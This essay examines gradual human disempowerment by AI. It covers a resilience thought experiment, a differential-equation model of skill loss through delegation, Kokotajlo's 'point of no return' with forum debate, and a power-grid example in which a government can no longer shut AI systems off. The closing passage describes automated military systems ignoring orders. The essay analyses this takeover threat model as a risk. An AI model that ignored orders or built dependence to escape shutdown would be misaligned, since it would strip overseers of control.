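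Kasirzadeh's account of gradual loss of control ends with critical thresholds and a trigger, although she compares the process to a frog in slowly heating water. Suppose a society with resilience r can survive any shock smaller than r, and the chance of a larger one in any year is e^(−r). If r starts at 10, the risk of collapse in the first year is about one in 22,000. If r then falls by half a point a year, the annual risk is about one in 150 after ten years and one in seven after sixteen. The shock that brought the society down could be one it would have survived easily a decade earlier, and people would probably blame the shock. Her scenario is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how fast resilience is really falling, or whether it is.

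### A model of declining human skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put a threshold inside a gradual process with a model of what happens to human skill when people delegate work to AI. Let H be human skill, K the capability of AI (each on a scale from 0 to 1), and D the share of work that people delegate. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning. People learn only from work they still do themselves, they need some skill to build on, and progress slows as they approach mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, stands for what training can teach people who have no skill left. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. Delegation changes according to

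dD/dt = D(1 − D)(γ(K − H) + δD̄)

where D̄ is the average share that everybody else delegates. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are doing it. This sets up a loop, because delegating makes people less skilled, and being less skilled gives them more reason to delegate.

The equations have two stable outcomes while K is below 1. In one, people keep their skill and do the work themselves, and in the other they delegate everything and forget how to do it. The first becomes unstable only when K reaches 1. The threshold near 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps. Some of them become dependent early by chance and influence the rest. Newcomers arrive with only the average skill of the group, so each fall in that average makes the next one easier.

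| AI capability (K) | Human skill at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Changing the rates of learning and forgetting, the strength of social pressure and the range of work AI can do moved the threshold within the range 0.82 to 0.92, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of numbers. These runs don't test whether the equations describe people, since they all used the same equations. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, which include treating skill as a single quantity and keeping AI capability fixed throughout.

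The evidence for the rate of forgetting is weak. Students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17 percent lower in an exam without it after four sessions, which gives a forgetting rate of 4.7 percent a session. Doctors examining patients' bowels became 21 percent worse at finding growths without AI after 12 weeks of using it, which gives 2 percent a week. Any decline would have produced some rate, so matching one number in each case does not test the model. Other students in the GPT-4 study used a version that gave hints without answers, and their scores did not fall, so how people use AI matters as well as how good it is.

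Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use standing in for delegation. With three parameters, it accounted for about 95 percent of the variation. But scores in countries with more internet use could have fallen for many other reasons, and the declines were far too small to show whether a sudden drop would follow. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

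It is also unclear where real AI falls on the scale. The researchers divided AI models' scores on four tests, including medical and legal exams, by human experts' scores. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, so on a literal reading AI passed the threshold then. But passing exams is much easier than doing a professional's job, and the researchers treat these figures as upper limits.

The model's most alarming result is that a society that had delegated a skill for a decade might need centuries to recover it. This estimate depends heavily on ε. In the paper's test, recovery took 78 units of time with ε at 0.01 and 28 with ε at 0.25. If teachers and textbooks survived, recovery would probably be much faster, since children with access to both learn arithmetic within a few years.

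Its practical advice doesn't depend on the exact threshold. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their remaining skill from 0.16 to 0.31. American aviation regulators already encourage pilots to fly by hand in quiet parts of a flight to preserve their skills.

### When is it too late?

If losses build up like this, the important date may come before AI visibly takes charge. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people trying to reduce the risk should care about the point of no return, when they lose the ability to reduce it much. That point could come years earlier. In three of his examples, it comes while humans still hold every office. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger are about to build their own. In the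 second, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that there is too much political opposition to restraining them. In the third, AI-generated persuasion has divided people so badly that no government will listen.

A reviewer on the online forum LessWrong objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what somebody can do. The reviewer imagined a falling ball and a net that can stop it only below a certain speed. A ball dropped from 100 metres lands after about four and a half seconds. If the net can stop it at up to 20 metres a second, the point of no return comes after about two seconds. With a net that can stop it at up to 30 metres a second, that point comes after about three. So nobody could work out the point of no return first and then use it to choose a net.

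The reviewer also doubted that there would be any single date when control would be lost. On this view, people lost some influence over the outcome when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on the problem.

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. He replied that he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group that has some influence now, and that the point comes when the group has lost most of that influence. By that definition it is still in the future, however much influence the group had lost before. He had also written in his essay that influence might fade over several years and might already be fading. He offered to describe the single date as a simplified model.

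Another commenter pointed out that people also learn more over time. Suppose a group can move events by 100 units today but has only a 60 percent chance of pushing in the right direction. Acting now does 20 units of good on average (60 minus 40). If its influence halves in four years while its chance of being right rises to 90 percent, waiting until then does 40 units of good on average. If it waits another four years, its influence halves again and its chance rises to 95 percent, so it does only about 23. But if its influence falls to 20 units in the first four years, it does better to act today. The advice to deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges therefore depends on influence fading slowly, which is hard to check.

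Suppose 1,000 people can run a country's electricity grid by hand, the country needs 300 of them to do so, and a tenth of those remaining retire each year without being replaced. In the twelfth year the number falls below 300. The grid still delivers as much power as before, the AI systems running it score no higher on any test, and ministers still sign the orders, but the government can no longer switch those systems off without losing electricity. If the systems keep working while it trains new staff, the government can rebuild its manual workforce until the last instructors retire, perhaps decades later. If they stop or turn hostile, it can't recover. The point of no return therefore depends on what goes wrong, and the government could pass the first one without noticing.

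*What failure looks like* ends with a similar case, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that it is ignored. Their earlier orders may have matched what the automated systems would have done anyway, so years of obedience would not have shown them when they lost control.
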